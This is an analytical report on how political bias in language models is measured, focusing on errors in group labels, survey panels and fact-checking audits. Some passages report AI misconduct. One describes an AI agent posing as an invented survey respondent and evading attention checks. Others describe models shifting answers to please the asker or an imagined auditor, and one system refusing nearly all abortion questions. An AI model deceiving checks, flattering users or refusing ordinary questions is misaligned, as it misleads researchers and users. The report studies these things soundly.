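Political scientists also distinguish symbolic ideology, the name people give their politics, from operational ideology, the positions they take on issues. Christopher Ellis and James Stimson found in *Ideology in America* (2012) that Americans were more likely to call themselves conservative than liberal, yet on the whole wanted the government to do and spend more. Lloyd Free and Hadley Cantril had found a similar split in 1964. About half the public was conservative on general statements about government, but about 65% was liberal on specific programmes.

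A model that always favours higher spending on health care may agree with many self-described conservatives. These people have not mislabelled themselves, and an auditor studying how conservatives see the model should keep them in the group. But to find out whether the model represents opposition to government spending, the auditor needs to ask about spending.

### Outdated and false answers

A stored answer can go out of date. Kirk and colleagues used Prolific profiles to recruit people country by country, but some participants were born or lived in countries the researchers had not recruited from. The researchers suggest that these participants' profiles were outdated or incorrect. Party identification can also change, and survey audits often use answers that are several years old. If 10% of the people in each of two equally sized groups had switched sides since they answered, both predictive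 values would be 0.9, and the attenuation factor would be 0.8.

Whether participants report their identity before or after rating can also matter. Someone who has just rated 350 conversations, many of them about race, may think differently about their own identity on the form that follows. Asking about identity first, as in PRISM, avoids this but could make participants more conscious of their group while they rate. Either order could make errors in the label correlate with the ratings.

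People who do paid work online also have a reason to lie if a study is open only to certain groups. The resulting mislabelling is worst for small groups. Suppose 2% of workers belong to the target group and 1% of the others falsely claim to. Out of 10,000 workers, 200 real members and 98 impostors would qualify, so about a third of the sample would be mislabelled. Auditors can make lying less tempting by asking about many traits before they reveal which one qualifies. Asking only after the work is done, as Aroyo and colleagues did, removes the reward for lying on that form, but not on any earlier form used for recruitment.

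Quality checks do little to catch annotators who lie about their identity, because an attentive liar would pass them. Zhang and colleagues removed more than 350 annotators who had failed several checks, such as whether they noticed that only one reply was relevant to the prompt.

The checks can also change the makeup of the groups. In the balanced part of DICES, they removed 14 of the 61 men but only 5 of the 62 women, and 6 of the 29 Black raters but none of the 22 Latine raters. Homan and colleagues treat unusually frequent disagreement with other raters as one sign of unreliable work. They inspected each suspicious case by hand, but a rule like this could still remove sincere people with minority views, which would make the groups look more alike.

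### What a correct label predicts

Even a correct label may be a poor predictor of how an individual will rate a text. Inferring a person's behaviour from their group's average is known as the ecological fallacy. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, give the example that White annotators may on average be more likely to call African American English toxic, but this need not be true of any particular White annotator.

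They tested how much group membership helps to predict toxicity ratings by 5,002 American annotators. Their basic model had a separate component for each annotator, trained on that person's own ratings. A second version added a component shared by everyone of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. In a third, the researchers shuffled people among the groups at random. If membership carried useful information, the real groups should have beaten the random ones:

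| Annotators | Own ratings only | With real groups | With random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Women | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Aged 18–24 | 59.4 | 60.4 | 60.5 |

The scores are macro F1 on a scale to 100. None of the differences is statistically significant.

This experiment shows that group membership adds little once a model has about 20 of a person's ratings. The groups could still differ in their average ratings, because a person's own ratings already reflect any influence their group has on them. The same caveat applies to an analysis by Homan and colleagues, in which the identities of the rater and the conversation accounted for 58.8% of the variation in safety ratings. Adding race, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection raised this only to 60.4%. The 44 raters with no recorded race probably dropped out of the second calculation, so even that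 small rise may partly reflect a change of sample.

A fairer test of group labels is whether they help a model predict ratings by people who were not in its training data. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, ran this test with 147,297 ratings by 2,614 annotators, who had judged the intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment of texts. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small language model, on four versions of the data: the text alone, the text with the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), the text with an identification number for the annotator, and the text with both.

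When the same annotators appeared in training and testing, adding their demographics improved the predictions a little, and adding their identification numbers improved them much more. Adding both was no better than adding the numbers alone. For new annotators, none of these additions helped noticeably.

The researchers then found why demographics had seemed to help at first. Most of the gain came from annotators whose combination of four traits was unique in the data, such as the only Pacific Islander man aged 45 to 49 with a high-school education. The traits identified these annotators individually, and the model had learned to recognise them. The gain was small and inconsistent for combinations that many annotators shared, so the model had learned almost nothing about groups.

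Small samples explain some of this. The DICES safety data left only 86 annotators for training, too few to learn much about any combination of traits. But the sentiment data had 1,036 training annotators, and demographics did not noticeably help with new annotators there either.

### Why a small average gap can still matter

These results are evidence against using a person's group, such as women or conservatives, to guess what that person wants. They are much weaker evidence against comparing group averages, because a difference that hardly helps to predict individuals can still affect many people.

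Suppose two groups rate a chatbot, and each group's scores are normally distributed with the same spread. Group A's mean is 0.2 standard deviations above group B's. The two distributions overlap by 92%. Someone picked at random from A scores higher than someone picked at random from B 56% of the time, and 42% of B scores above A's average. If the groups are equal in size, membership explains only 1% of the variation in scores, and an auditor guessing people's group from their scores would be right 54% of the time.

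Suppose people give up on the chatbot if their score is more than two standard deviations below A's mean. Then 2.3% of A and 3.6% of B would give up. With ten million users in each group, B would lose about 130,000 more people than A, even though typical members of the two groups differ very little.

Kirk and colleagues found that group membership mattered when they simulated letting different samples of 100 Americans choose one language model for everybody, based on the sample's average ratings. When all 100 were White, the choice suited the population as a whole at least as well as one made by a representative sample, but it left non-White people worse off, which wasn't visible in the population average. Even the most popular model was its raters' favourite at most 45% of the time, so choosing the best model for a group still leaves most individuals without their favourite.

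Orlikowski and colleagues also accept that group averages can serve as a starting estimate when nothing else is known about a person. A developer personalising a chatbot should replace that estimate with the user's own choices as soon as possible. Auditors still have to compare groups to find out whether a chatbot serves one worse than another.

Comparing self-assigned groups reliably takes many people. With one score per person, an audit needs about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.2 standard deviations. With 25 in each, about the size of the racial groups in DICES, the chance is 11%. If random errors in the labels shrink the observed gap to 0.56 times its true size, the audit needs about 1,250 people per group for the same 80% chance. Finding no significant gap in a small rater dataset is therefore poor evidence that the groups agree.

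### Who takes the work

Crowd workers can describe themselves truthfully and still be unlike the rest of their group. PRISM's participants all spoke English and were disproportionately White, Western and educated. Most had already used language models, at a time when chatbots were still new to many people.

Zhang and colleagues tried to recruit annotators who matched each country's users of generative AI by age, gender, ethnicity and education, and they explain why they could not. Annotators over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call. In India, 69% of the annotators were men and 74% were under 35. All the instructions were in English, which made it harder to recruit people with less schooling outside the United States. Even among the Americans, 77% had completed a degree or other course after secondary school.

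The researchers then selected 2,215 people whose age, gender and ethnicity came closer to the targets. They warn against treating this subset as fully representative, because they had to give up matching education and never tried to match politics. A Black or conservative annotator in the subset is still likely to be a graduate.

Differences in who chooses to take part can distort the gap between two groups even when everyone is labeled correctly. Suppose 30% of conservatives are graduates, and conservative graduates give a chatbot 70 points while other conservatives give it 50. Liberals give it 70 whatever their education. The true averages are 70 for liberals and 56 for conservatives, a gap of 14 points. If 77% of the conservatives in the sample are graduates, their average rises to 65.4 and the gap shrinks to 4.6. Weighting the answers by education would restore the 14-point gap, but it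 could not correct for differences between conservatives who rate chatbots for money and equally educated conservatives who never would.

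## Survey panels as the measure of what a group thinks

People who rate chatbots for money are rarely typical of their group, so auditors usually use a survey panel to find out what Republicans or retired people think. The panel supplies both the group labels and the opinions that auditors compare with the model's answers. This benchmark can be wrong even if every respondent is labeled correctly, because it depends on who joined the panel and how honestly and how recently they answered.

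### How OpinionQA works

OpinionQA, the 2023 audit from *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, uses 1,498 questions from 15 surveys that Pew ran on its American Trends Panel between 2017 and 2021. Each survey had between 2,524 and 10,221 respondents. Santurkar's team sorted the respondents into 60 groups by self-reported traits such as party, religion, income or age.

The researchers gave each model a question with lettered answers and recorded the probability of each letter as the next piece of text. Models output these probabilities as logarithms. Suppose the values for A, B and C are −0.5, −1.5 and −3.0. The corresponding probabilities are 0.61, 0.22 and 0.05, which add up to 0.88 because other continuations also have some probability. Dividing each by 0.88 gives the model's answer distribution of 0.69, 0.25 and 0.06.

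A group's score is the Wasserstein score described earlier, averaged over the questions. A model scores 1 only if it reproduces the group's distribution of answers on every question. If 60% of a group says yes, a model that says yes with probability 0.6 scores 1, while a model that always says yes scores 0.6, even though it gives the group's most popular answer. The score treats the share of people who give an answer as equivalent to the probability that a single model gives it when it has to pick a letter, although these are different things.

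The nine models, from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, are now outdated. Their answers differed from the American public's about as much as Democrats' and Republicans' answers on climate change differ from each other. Models not trained on human feedback were closest to people with lower incomes and moderate politics. Models trained on it were closer to liberal and well-educated people, and one put more than 99% of its probability on approving of Joe Biden. The groups whose opinions the models reflected worst included widowed people and people aged 65 and over. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group did not remove the mismatch.

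### What newer models show

In April 2026, Törnberg and Schimmel found the same lean in six models released in 2024 and 2025. Across all 1,540 questions, the models were only modestly closer to Democrats. On the 293 questions that divided the parties most, the models were closer to Democrats 75% to 82% of the time. The share for the remaining questions works out to roughly 51% to 60%.

The result on the remaining questions is weak partly because the researchers had each model answer with a single letter instead of reading off the model's probabilities. On a yes/no question, a model that picks one answer is closer to whichever party chose that answer more often, even if 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans did. Sampling error in the survey can easily determine which party leads when the gap is that small, so such questions pull the overall share toward 50%.

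The six models also leaned left on two other questionnaires, Pew's Political Typology quiz and the Political Compass Test, an online quiz of 62 statements. On the Political Compass they scored between −1.23 and −0.42, where −2 is furthest left and +2 furthest right. The test's wording doesn't explain the left lean, since someone who agreed with every statement would get a right-wing score. Törnberg and Schimmel counted 36 statements that right-wing people would agree with and only 20 that left-wing people would.

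*Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) placed 25 of 26 models in the left-libertarian quarter of the Political Compass. Closed models, which users can reach only through the developer, were more culturally progressive than models that anyone can download. But the political leaning a model shows on questionnaires may not carry over to concrete decisions. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) cites a study by Barmettler in which most models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 real Swiss referendums.

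### Who ends up in a probability panel

Researchers who run a probability panel, such as Pew's, choose at random whom to invite. According to Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026), Pew draws addresses from a postal file that covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population, writes to those households, and asks the adult with the next birthday to take part. It pays people $5 to $20 per survey, depending on how hard their part of the population is to reach, and interviews people by telephone if they prefer.

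In August 2026, 92% of the panel members Pew contacted completed the survey. That rate excludes everyone who never joined the panel or later dropped out. Of every 1,000 people Pew tries to recruit, about 120 answer the recruitment survey, 89 agree to join the panel, 36 are still active when the new survey starts, and 33 complete it, which gives a cumulative response rate of 3%.

A low response rate skews the answers only to the extent that the missing people differ from those who respond, as with people whom a labelling method misses. With 97% missing, even a small difference would matter, so Pew tries to remove the differences it knows about by weighting. If a group makes up 10% of adults but only 5% of respondents, each respondent from that group counts double.

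Pew weights its sample by age, gender, education, race, region, religion and several other traits, including how often people use the internet and whether they volunteer. It also matches the sample to the turnout and result of the 2024 presidential election. These weights can correct the share of Republicans in the sample, but the Republicans who respond may still not be representative of Republicans overall.

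Suppose 30% of Republicans distrust institutions and rarely answer surveys. Of these, 20% support some policy, compared with 50% of other Republicans, so true support is 41%. If distrustful people make up only 10% of the Republicans who respond, measured support is 47%. Giving every Republican a larger weight leaves it at 47%. Pew's weights adjust party by race and by age, but not by education. An audit that compares a model with Republicans could therefore be using a Republican sample with too many graduates.

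Weighting also can't represent people the survey excludes. Pew interviews in English and Spanish, so its Asian American sample leaves out people who don't speak either language well enough to take part.

### What 150 respondents can tell

Weights make a sample less precise, because a few people with large weights can dominate the result. The effective number of answers is the size of an unweighted random sample that would be equally precise. A standard approximation is

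effective answers = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

The design effect is the actual number of respondents divided by the effective number. If 120 respondents have a weight of 1 and 30 have a weight of 4, the weights sum to 240 and their squares sum to 600. The effective number of respondents is 240²/600, or 96, so the design effect is 150/96, or about 1.56. The 30 respondents with the larger weight account for half of the group's measured opinion.

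With a design effect of 1.6, 150 respondents provide 150 / 1.6, or about 94, effective answers. If opinion in the group is evenly split, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 94) = 0.10

or about 10 percentage points either way. Without the design effect it would be 8. For the difference between two such groups, the margin is about 14 points. An auditor who finds that 60% of one group and 50% of the other support a policy can't tell from this question whether the groups differ.

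Pew's figures are similar. In its August 2026 survey, the 252 respondents born in 2001 or later had a margin of error of 7.5 points, which corresponds to an effective sample size of about 171. Pew can get more precise figures for a small group by surveying more people from that group and then weighting them down to their share of the population. It did this in the August survey by inviting every non-Hispanic Asian adult in the panel.

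Small samples also make a close match look worse than it is. Suppose a group is evenly split on every yes/no question and a model reproduces its true opinions perfectly. With 94 effective answers, the measured share of the group answering yes is too high or too low by 4 percentage points on average. Wasserstein distance counts errors in both directions as distance, so the model's score averages 0.96 instead of 1. For a group with 3,750 effective answers, it averages 0.99. Asking more questions makes these averages more stable but doesn't raise the lower one. When the model's share is clearly above or below the group's, the errors mostly cancel, so the problem mainly affects groups that the model represents well.

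### Respondents who invent their group

Probability panels are expensive, so many researchers use opt-in panels, whose members sign themselves up, often through advertisements, and earn a small reward for each survey. The greatest risk for an audit is that some members answer insincerely, including about who they are.

A 2023 opt-in poll reported that 20% of American adults under 30 agreed that "the Holocaust is a myth". Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* reports that only 3% agreed when Pew repeated the question on its own panel. The opt-in poll also found that 48% of adults under 30 thought abortion should be illegal or legal only in special circumstances, compared with 23% on Pew's panel. If insincere respondents account for the whole difference on abortion, they made up at least a third of the supposed young adults, even if they all chose an anti-abortion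 answer.

A model that always rejects the statement about the Holocaust would score 0.97 with young adults using Pew's figures and 0.80 using the opt-in poll's. An auditor using the poll could conclude that the model represents young people poorly, when the lower score is due to respondents who may not be young.

In another opt-in survey, Pew asked people whether they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. Almost no American has one, but 12% of respondents under 30 said they did, as did 24% of those who called themselves Hispanic and 2% of those who didn't. So at least about a quarter of the "Hispanic" respondents gave a false answer, and the share who were insincere would be higher if some insincere people happened to answer no.

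Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, asked 11,114 opt-in respondents four such questions, including whether they had visited the International Space Station. Eighteen percent said yes to at least one. Respondents who said they were Hispanic failed 22 percentage points more often than White respondents. Mercer stresses that this doesn't make Hispanic people poor survey-takers. Insincere respondents tend to claim that they are young or Hispanic, perhaps because researchers often look for such people. Many surveys also ask about Hispanic identity as a yes/no question, and some insincere respondents say yes to everything.

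Respondents who say yes to every question produce a differential error, because the same habit determines both their group label and their recorded opinion. Suppose 150 Hispanic and 850 other respondents answer honestly, and 30% of each group agrees with some statement. Another 60 people, fewer than 6% of the sample, say yes to every question. All 60 count as Hispanic and as agreeing, so measured agreement is 50% among Hispanic respondents and 30% among the rest.

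Screening helps if it removes insincere respondents. In Mercer's sample, 7% of respondents said yes to at least 10 of 15 questions, many of them about uncommon traits. Removing everyone who had failed a trap question cut this share to 1%. Keeping only people whose name and address matched a voter file instead raised it from 7% to 12%, and to 25% among those under 30. Matching removed the respondents who had declined to give their contact details, about half of the sample, and most of them were honest. It kept some insincere respondents who gave details that matched a voter, though the details were not necessarily their own.

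Screening can also expose a bias that insincere answers hid. Before screening, Mercer's sample had Donald Trump and Kamala Harris tied at 48% in the 2024 election, which Trump won by about 2 points. After screening by each of the three methods Mercer tried, Harris led by 3 to 7 points. The sincere respondents included too many Harris voters, while people who said yes to 10 or more questions favoured Trump by 30 points. In an earlier study, such people favoured Joe Biden, the winner in 2020, by 34 points or more. They probably name whoever won, so an auditor who labels people by their reported vote would put most of them in the winning side's group.

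### AI agents that answer surveys

Westwood built an AI agent that completes online surveys as an invented person (*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, 2025). Its answers stay consistent with that person's age, education and politics, so a check for contradictory answers would not expose the false group label. The agent also passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks.

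It is less clear how many agents are in real panels. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that completing a survey is much easier than staying in a managed panel, where an agent would also need a believable account history and would have to evade checks on its device. Westwood did not test whether an agent could do this. An employee of Prolific, which sells access to such a panel, and a former adviser to the company co-wrote the reply, and the journal that published Westwood's paper rejected it. Still, the distinction is sound. For now, there is better evidence of fraud by people than by agents. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes an industry in which people trade worker accounts and advice on how to get into paid surveys.

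Survey answers from AI agents would cause an unusual problem for alignment audits, because the human benchmark would then include language model output. If 10% of a group's answers came from agents that answered exactly like the audited model, the measured distance between the model and the group would shrink by 10%, and a true score of 0.6 would become 0.64. Pew's panel is safer because people can't volunteer for it, though a member could still let an AI system answer.

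### Old answers and new models

When Törnberg and Schimmel tested their models in 2026, the survey answers were five to nine years old. People who were 18 to 29 in the oldest surveys, from 2017, had reached their late twenties or thirties, so a benchmark of "young adults" built from those surveys includes nobody who was 20 in 2026.

Opinions also change, which can reverse a finding about which group a model is closer to, even if both groups shift by the same amount. Suppose 60% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans supported a policy in 2018, and support has since risen by 10 points in both parties. A model that assigns a probability of 0.5 to supporting the policy is 10 points from Democrats and 20 from Republicans on the 2018 answers, but 20 points from Democrats and 10 from Republicans on current ones.

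Some old survey questions no longer mean the same thing. A question about how the president is doing his job referred to Donald Trump in 2019, to Joe Biden in 2021 and to Trump again in 2026. Auditors can drop such questions. For the rest, they can look for a recent survey with the same wording. If opinion has moved by more than the difference between the model's distances to the two parties, auditors can't tell from the old benchmark which party the model is closer to now.

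### Asking people which way an answer slants

The rating study by Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, described earlier, had people judge the models' answers directly, so it did not rely on old opinions. Its 10,007 raters made 180,126 judgements, about 18 each. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) explains that the raters compared anonymised answers head to head, so they could not react to a company's reputation.

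The number of judgements overstates the amount of independent evidence, because someone who sees slant in one answer probably sees it in others. If two judgements by the same person had a correlation of 0.1, the design effect would be 1 + 17 × 0.1, or 2.7, and the study would contain the equivalent of about 67,000 independent judgements. That is still plenty for an overall result, but a result for one model on one topic would rest on far fewer.

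Harrison reports that Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven. This is evidence against the explanation that the ratings only reflect people's tendency to see bias against their own side, because Democrats would then have seen a slant to the right. Raters also saw about four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's, which on average they could hardly distinguish from neutral.

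The agreement is also largely, though not completely, safe from wrong party labels. Suppose Republicans see a left slant of 0.30 on some scale and Democrats see none. If 10% of the people labelled Democrats are really Republicans, the Democrats' average becomes 0.03, which would be statistically significant in a large enough sample. When 90% of the labels in both groups are right, the slant measured among Democrats must be more than a ninth of that measured among Republicans to show that real Democrats see any.

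Both parties could agree that a text is slanted and be wrong, because they may share a mistaken idea of what neutral looks like, and Hall points out that an accurate answer can seem slanted. The researchers chose topics that depend mainly on values, such as the death penalty, where no answer is simply correct. The ratings also measure something different from OpinionQA's scores, since a model could seem left-leaning to Democrats and still be to the right of most of them on the issue.

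Perceived slant can change quickly as companies release new models. Hall's *AI's Political Architecture* describes a second round in late summer 2025, in which raters found xAI's Grok the most left-leaning of the major models, and Democrats saw a left slant in only three of five. Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers that seemed unslanted highest in quality. Hall also found that language models often disagree with people about which answers are slanted, so auditors can't yet replace human raters with a cheaper model judge.

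### When the answer depends on who asks

All these designs treat the model as having one set of answers. But in Törnberg and Schimmel's second experiment, described earlier, adding one sentence about the asker, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question," changed the answers.

| Stated identity of the asker | Share of 500 partisan questions on which models were closer to Democrats | How often models said the asker wanted the Democratic answer |
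|---|---|---|
| None | 70–77% | 75% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

The conservative sentence lowered the share by 28 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model, while the progressive one raised it by 10 to 17. The average shift in Wasserstein distance was 0.081 to the right and 0.010 to the left, a ratio of eight to one. On the Political Compass, GPT-5 moved from −1.07 to +0.47. Five of the six models crossed the centre, and GPT-4o stayed on the left.

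Much of the asymmetry in the shares arises because they had less room to move left than right. At the midpoints of the ranges, the progressive sentence raised the share from 73.5% to 89%, or 58% of the way to 100%, while the conservative sentence lowered it to 28.5%, or 61% of the way to zero. So the models may have a similar tendency to adapt to either side, even though adapting to a conservative changes many more answers.

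For the last column of the table, Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear on the 30 most partisan questions. The models usually named the Democratic answer, even when the asker stated no identity. When asked to describe the asker, they described a researcher, pollster or academic 94% of the time. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that part of the usual left lean is an attempt to please an imagined auditor. But the answers hardly changed when the asker claimed to be a student, a retiree or an ordinary American, so the lean isn't limited to answers given to apparent researchers.

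The models might instead have read the conservative sentence as an instruction to write like a conservative. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably explains some of the shift. They argue that it doesn't explain all of it, because the models that started furthest left moved furthest right, with a correlation of 0.80. This is weak evidence, because models that end up in roughly the same place must have moved further if they started further away.

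Perfect labels for the survey respondents would not solve the problem. The model's lean toward Democrats on a question is

lean(asker) = distance(model's answers to this asker, Republicans) − distance(model's answers to this asker, Democrats)

Better labels make the Republican and Democratic benchmarks more accurate, but the model's answers still change with the asker. The auditor needs a separate result for each kind of asker, and can combine the results only by knowing what share of real users each kind makes up. If 40% of users revealed no politics, 30% came across as progressive Democrats and 30% as conservative Republicans, averaging the midpoints above by those shares would put the model closer to Democrats on about 65% of questions, instead of 73.5%. Estimating the shares requires political labels for the model's users, which have all the errors described in earlier sections.

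### Refusals and ordinary conversation

Timoneda tested the same idea in September 2026 under more natural conditions. In 7,500 conversations with six AI systems, a scripted user revealed a randomly assigned political identity through small talk, asked a political question and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Two language models from different developers scored the replies, and Timoneda checked their scores against human coding.

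The results support Törnberg and Schimmel's main point that a model's politics depend on the user, but not the idea that all models respond in the same way. On abortion, the systems differed sharply:

| System | Response to questions about abortion |
|---|---|
| GPT (OpenAI) | Answers and moves toward each user's view |
| Grok (xAI) | Moves toward conservatives but gives liberals centrist answers |
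| Claude (Anthropic) | Answers 35% of strongly conservative users and almost nobody else, without adopting their view |
| Gemma (Google) | Refuses almost everyone |

Five of the six systems kept the same position on climate change and Nazism regardless of who was asking. All six adapted to the user on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so they can adapt but don't on some subjects. The developer's policy on a topic therefore seems to matter as much as any general tendency to agree with users.

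Timoneda counts a reply that takes no position as a refusal and treats refusals as a result. Törnberg and Schimmel, who required a single-letter reply, excluded the 5% to 7% of replies they could not read as answers. When refusals are common, excluding them creates selection bias. If a fifth of users are strongly conservative and a system answers 35% of them but only 1% of everyone else, nearly 90% of its answers go to strong conservatives. An audit that averaged only the answers would mostly describe how the system treats strong conservatives and would miss that it refuses almost everyone else.

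An average can also hide a change between versions. On abortion, Grok 3 adapted to both liberals and conservatives, while Grok 4.3 adapted only to conservatives, yet Grok's average position stayed the same. Grok also inferred a user's politics and applied that label to gun control, which the user had not mentioned. If a system's label is wrong, a liberal may get the answers meant for a conservative. An auditor who sorts the conversations by users' true politics will then measure a smaller difference in treatment than the system makes between users it labels liberal and conservative.

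## Audits of AI fact-checking: unequal treatment or unequal behaviour

On X, users can tag an AI system in a reply and ask whether the post above is true. The answer is public, so researchers can audit a deployed model on real posts instead of invented prompts. These audits find that AI systems call posts by Republicans inaccurate more often than posts by Democrats. The systems may be treating the parties unequally, or the parties may be posting different things. Either way, the size of the gap depends on how the auditors determined which users were Republicans.

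### Verdicts from Grok and Perplexity

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, analysed 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests made on X between February and September 2025. The requests went to Grok and to a bot from Perplexity, an AI search company, and made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots.

People who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. Users from both parties were more likely to request checks on posts by Republicans. Both bots were also more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate.

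When Grok and Perplexity rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one rated the claim true and the other rated it false. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok's ratings matched those of human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, while the fact-checkers matched one another 64.0% of the time. In a revised version of the study from September 2026, which used 188 posts, Grok 3 matched the fact-checkers 57.9% of the time, nearly as often as they matched one another (59.3%) (Wack and Warren, 2026, *Fact-check?*).

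A bot that usually agrees with fact-checkers could still be biased, because an agreement rate doesn't show which party its errors favour. Suppose a bot checks 100 posts from each party, and 50 of each party's posts are false. If it wrongly calls 20 true Republican posts false and 20 false Democratic posts true, it is 80% accurate for both parties, but it rates 70% of the Republican posts false and only 30% of the Democratic ones.

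A higher rate of "false" verdicts for Republicans therefore has several possible causes, and more than one may apply. Republicans may post more false claims. Users may pick different kinds of posts to check from each party. The bots may judge Republican claims more harshly. The party labels may also depend on the same behaviour that the bots are judging.

### Unequal suspensions under an equal rule

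Researchers had already faced this problem with human moderation. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Mohsen Mosleh and four co-authors studied 9,000 Twitter users during the 2020 American election. Twitter suspended pro-Trump users 4.4 times as often as pro-Biden users, according to Slashdot's *Social Media Sanctions Hit Conservatives More, But Due to Content Sharing*. The pro-Trump users had also shared significantly more links to untrustworthy news sites. The researchers found similar patterns in other datasets covering 16 countries between 2016 and 2023.

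A neutral rule can produce unequal suspension rates if groups behave differently. Suppose a platform suspends half of all users who share more than ten links to untrustworthy sites, whatever their politics. If 20% of pro-Trump users and 5% of pro-Biden users exceed that number, the platform suspends 10% of the first group and 2.5% of the second. MIT Sloan (2024) describes the study as showing that differences in sharing could explain the suspensions, so the disparity alone is not evidence of biased policies.

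It isn't evidence of neutral policies either. To test for bias, an auditor would have to compare users who shared similar numbers of such links. If the platform suspended half the heavy sharers on one side and a fifth on the other, behaviour could not explain the whole disparity.

The *Nature* study still found the difference in sharing when politically balanced groups of ordinary people rated the sites, and also when only Republicans did. This is good evidence against the objection that "untrustworthy" may just mean "disliked by liberal experts". But the ratings cover whole websites, so an accurate article counts against the person who shares it if the site is rated poorly.

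Politicians' party affiliations are public, so a study of them avoids the problem of mislabelled users. *Social media sharing of low-quality news sources by political elites* examined American politicians' links and included a check using a second, independently compiled list of untrustworthy sites. By that list, the share of Republicans' links that led to such sites rose from 5.9% in 2016–2018 to 11.3% in 2020–2022, while the Democrats' share fell from 0.8% to 0.3%. Wrong party labels cannot have created this gap, although politicians are not typical users.

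### When X users are the judges

Community Notes, X's fact-checking system, relies on users instead of experts. Users write notes explaining why a post is misleading, and other users rate the notes. X displays a note only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful.

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, analysed English-language notes written between January 2023 and June 2024. Their headline result is that 2.3 times as many helpful notes were on posts by Republicans as on posts by Democrats. This ratio is the product of two smaller ones:

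| | Republicans' posts | Democrats' posts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes proposed | about 131,100 | about 87,200 | 1.5 |
| Share of those notes rated helpful | 10.41% | 6.78% | 1.5 |
| Notes rated helpful | 13,658 | 5,911 | 2.3 |

The number of proposed notes is a poor measure of how many posts are false, because contributors also write notes on posts they merely dislike. They proposed 1,011 notes on Joe Biden's posts, and only 13 were rated helpful.

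The researchers argue against rater bias mainly from the difference between the first and last rows. If Democrats among the contributors were targeting Republicans, the requirement for agreement across political lines should have reduced the imbalance. Instead, the Republican share rose from 60% of proposed notes to 70% of helpful ones. Differences in popularity or topic don't explain the increase. A note on a Republican's post had about 60% higher odds of being rated helpful, and 63% higher odds after the researchers adjusted for the topic and the author's verified status, followers and number of tweets.

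They also checked whether Republicans simply post more. In a random sample of 474,394 English-language posts from 2014 to 2024, Democrats posted more than Republicans, even after Elon Musk bought the platform and the Republican share grew.

This check counts posts but not how many people read them. Contributors can write notes only on posts they see, so if the most widely read political accounts were mostly Republican, Republicans' posts would attract more notes even if both parties posted falsehoods at the same rate. That could explain some of the difference in proposed notes, but not why raters found more of the notes on Republicans' posts helpful.

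A more serious objection is that the algorithm looks for agreement among the people who rate notes, and they may not represent the public. If most conservatives who distrust mainstream newspapers do not rate notes, the remaining raters on both sides may accept a newspaper article as proof that a post is false. Requiring agreement between left and right would not remove this assumption, because raters on both sides would share it.

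The requirement also limits which falsehoods the system can detect. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* explains that the system blocks notes whose early ratings are sharply polarised along ideological lines. Notes rated helpful therefore mostly concern errors that people on both sides recognise. If one party's false claims are more often about subjects that divide raters, the count of helpful notes will understate them.

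### Three ways to label the authors

For the Community Notes study, Renault and colleagues inferred users' parties mainly from the accounts they followed. One method gave a partisan score to anyone who followed at least one prominent political account and split these users into two parties at a score of zero. The other used Barberá's model and counted everyone who scored above 1 as a Republican and everyone else as a Democrat, so it generally labelled moderates as Democrats. If the two methods disagreed, or one had no result, the researchers used GPT-4o mini to infer a party from the user's 500 most recent tweets. They kept only users for whom at least two of the three methods agreed.

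The ratio of helpful notes was 1.7 with the first method alone, 2.1 with Barberá's model alone, and 2.3 with the combined labels. The direction is the same for all three, but the combined ratio is higher than either of the others, which could have happened in several ways.

Requiring agreement probably removed some random errors, which shrink ratios as well as differences. With equal numbers of posts from each party and 78% of labels correct on both sides, a true ratio of 4 would appear as 2.0. The requirement may also have removed moderates and kept committed partisans, who could be more likely to post misleading claims. In that case, the higher ratio is accurate for the users who remain but not for all Republicans and Democrats.

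Labelling users by their tweets carries another risk, because the 500 tweets may include the misleading ones. If GPT-4o mini associates a false claim about vaccines with Republicans, it may label a Democrat who posts it as a Republican. This cannot explain the whole result, since the ratios of 1.7 and 2.1 don't depend on the text. But labels based on follows can have a similar problem, since a vaccine sceptic with no party loyalty might follow several Republican politicians because they share that one view. The imbalance was also largest for health, where Republicans wrote 81.9% of the flagged posts.

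The researchers selected posts by language rather than country, so a British or Indian user who follows Donald Trump could also be mislabelled as a Republican.

Labels built from shared links would be much riskier in an audit of misinformation, as the next example shows. There are 1,000 Republicans and 1,000 Democrats, and the outcome is whether a person shares links to untrustworthy sites. In truth, 30% of Republicans and 20% of Democrats do. Most of the untrustworthy sites also count as right-wing, so a label based on links turns half of the Democrats who share them into Republicans:

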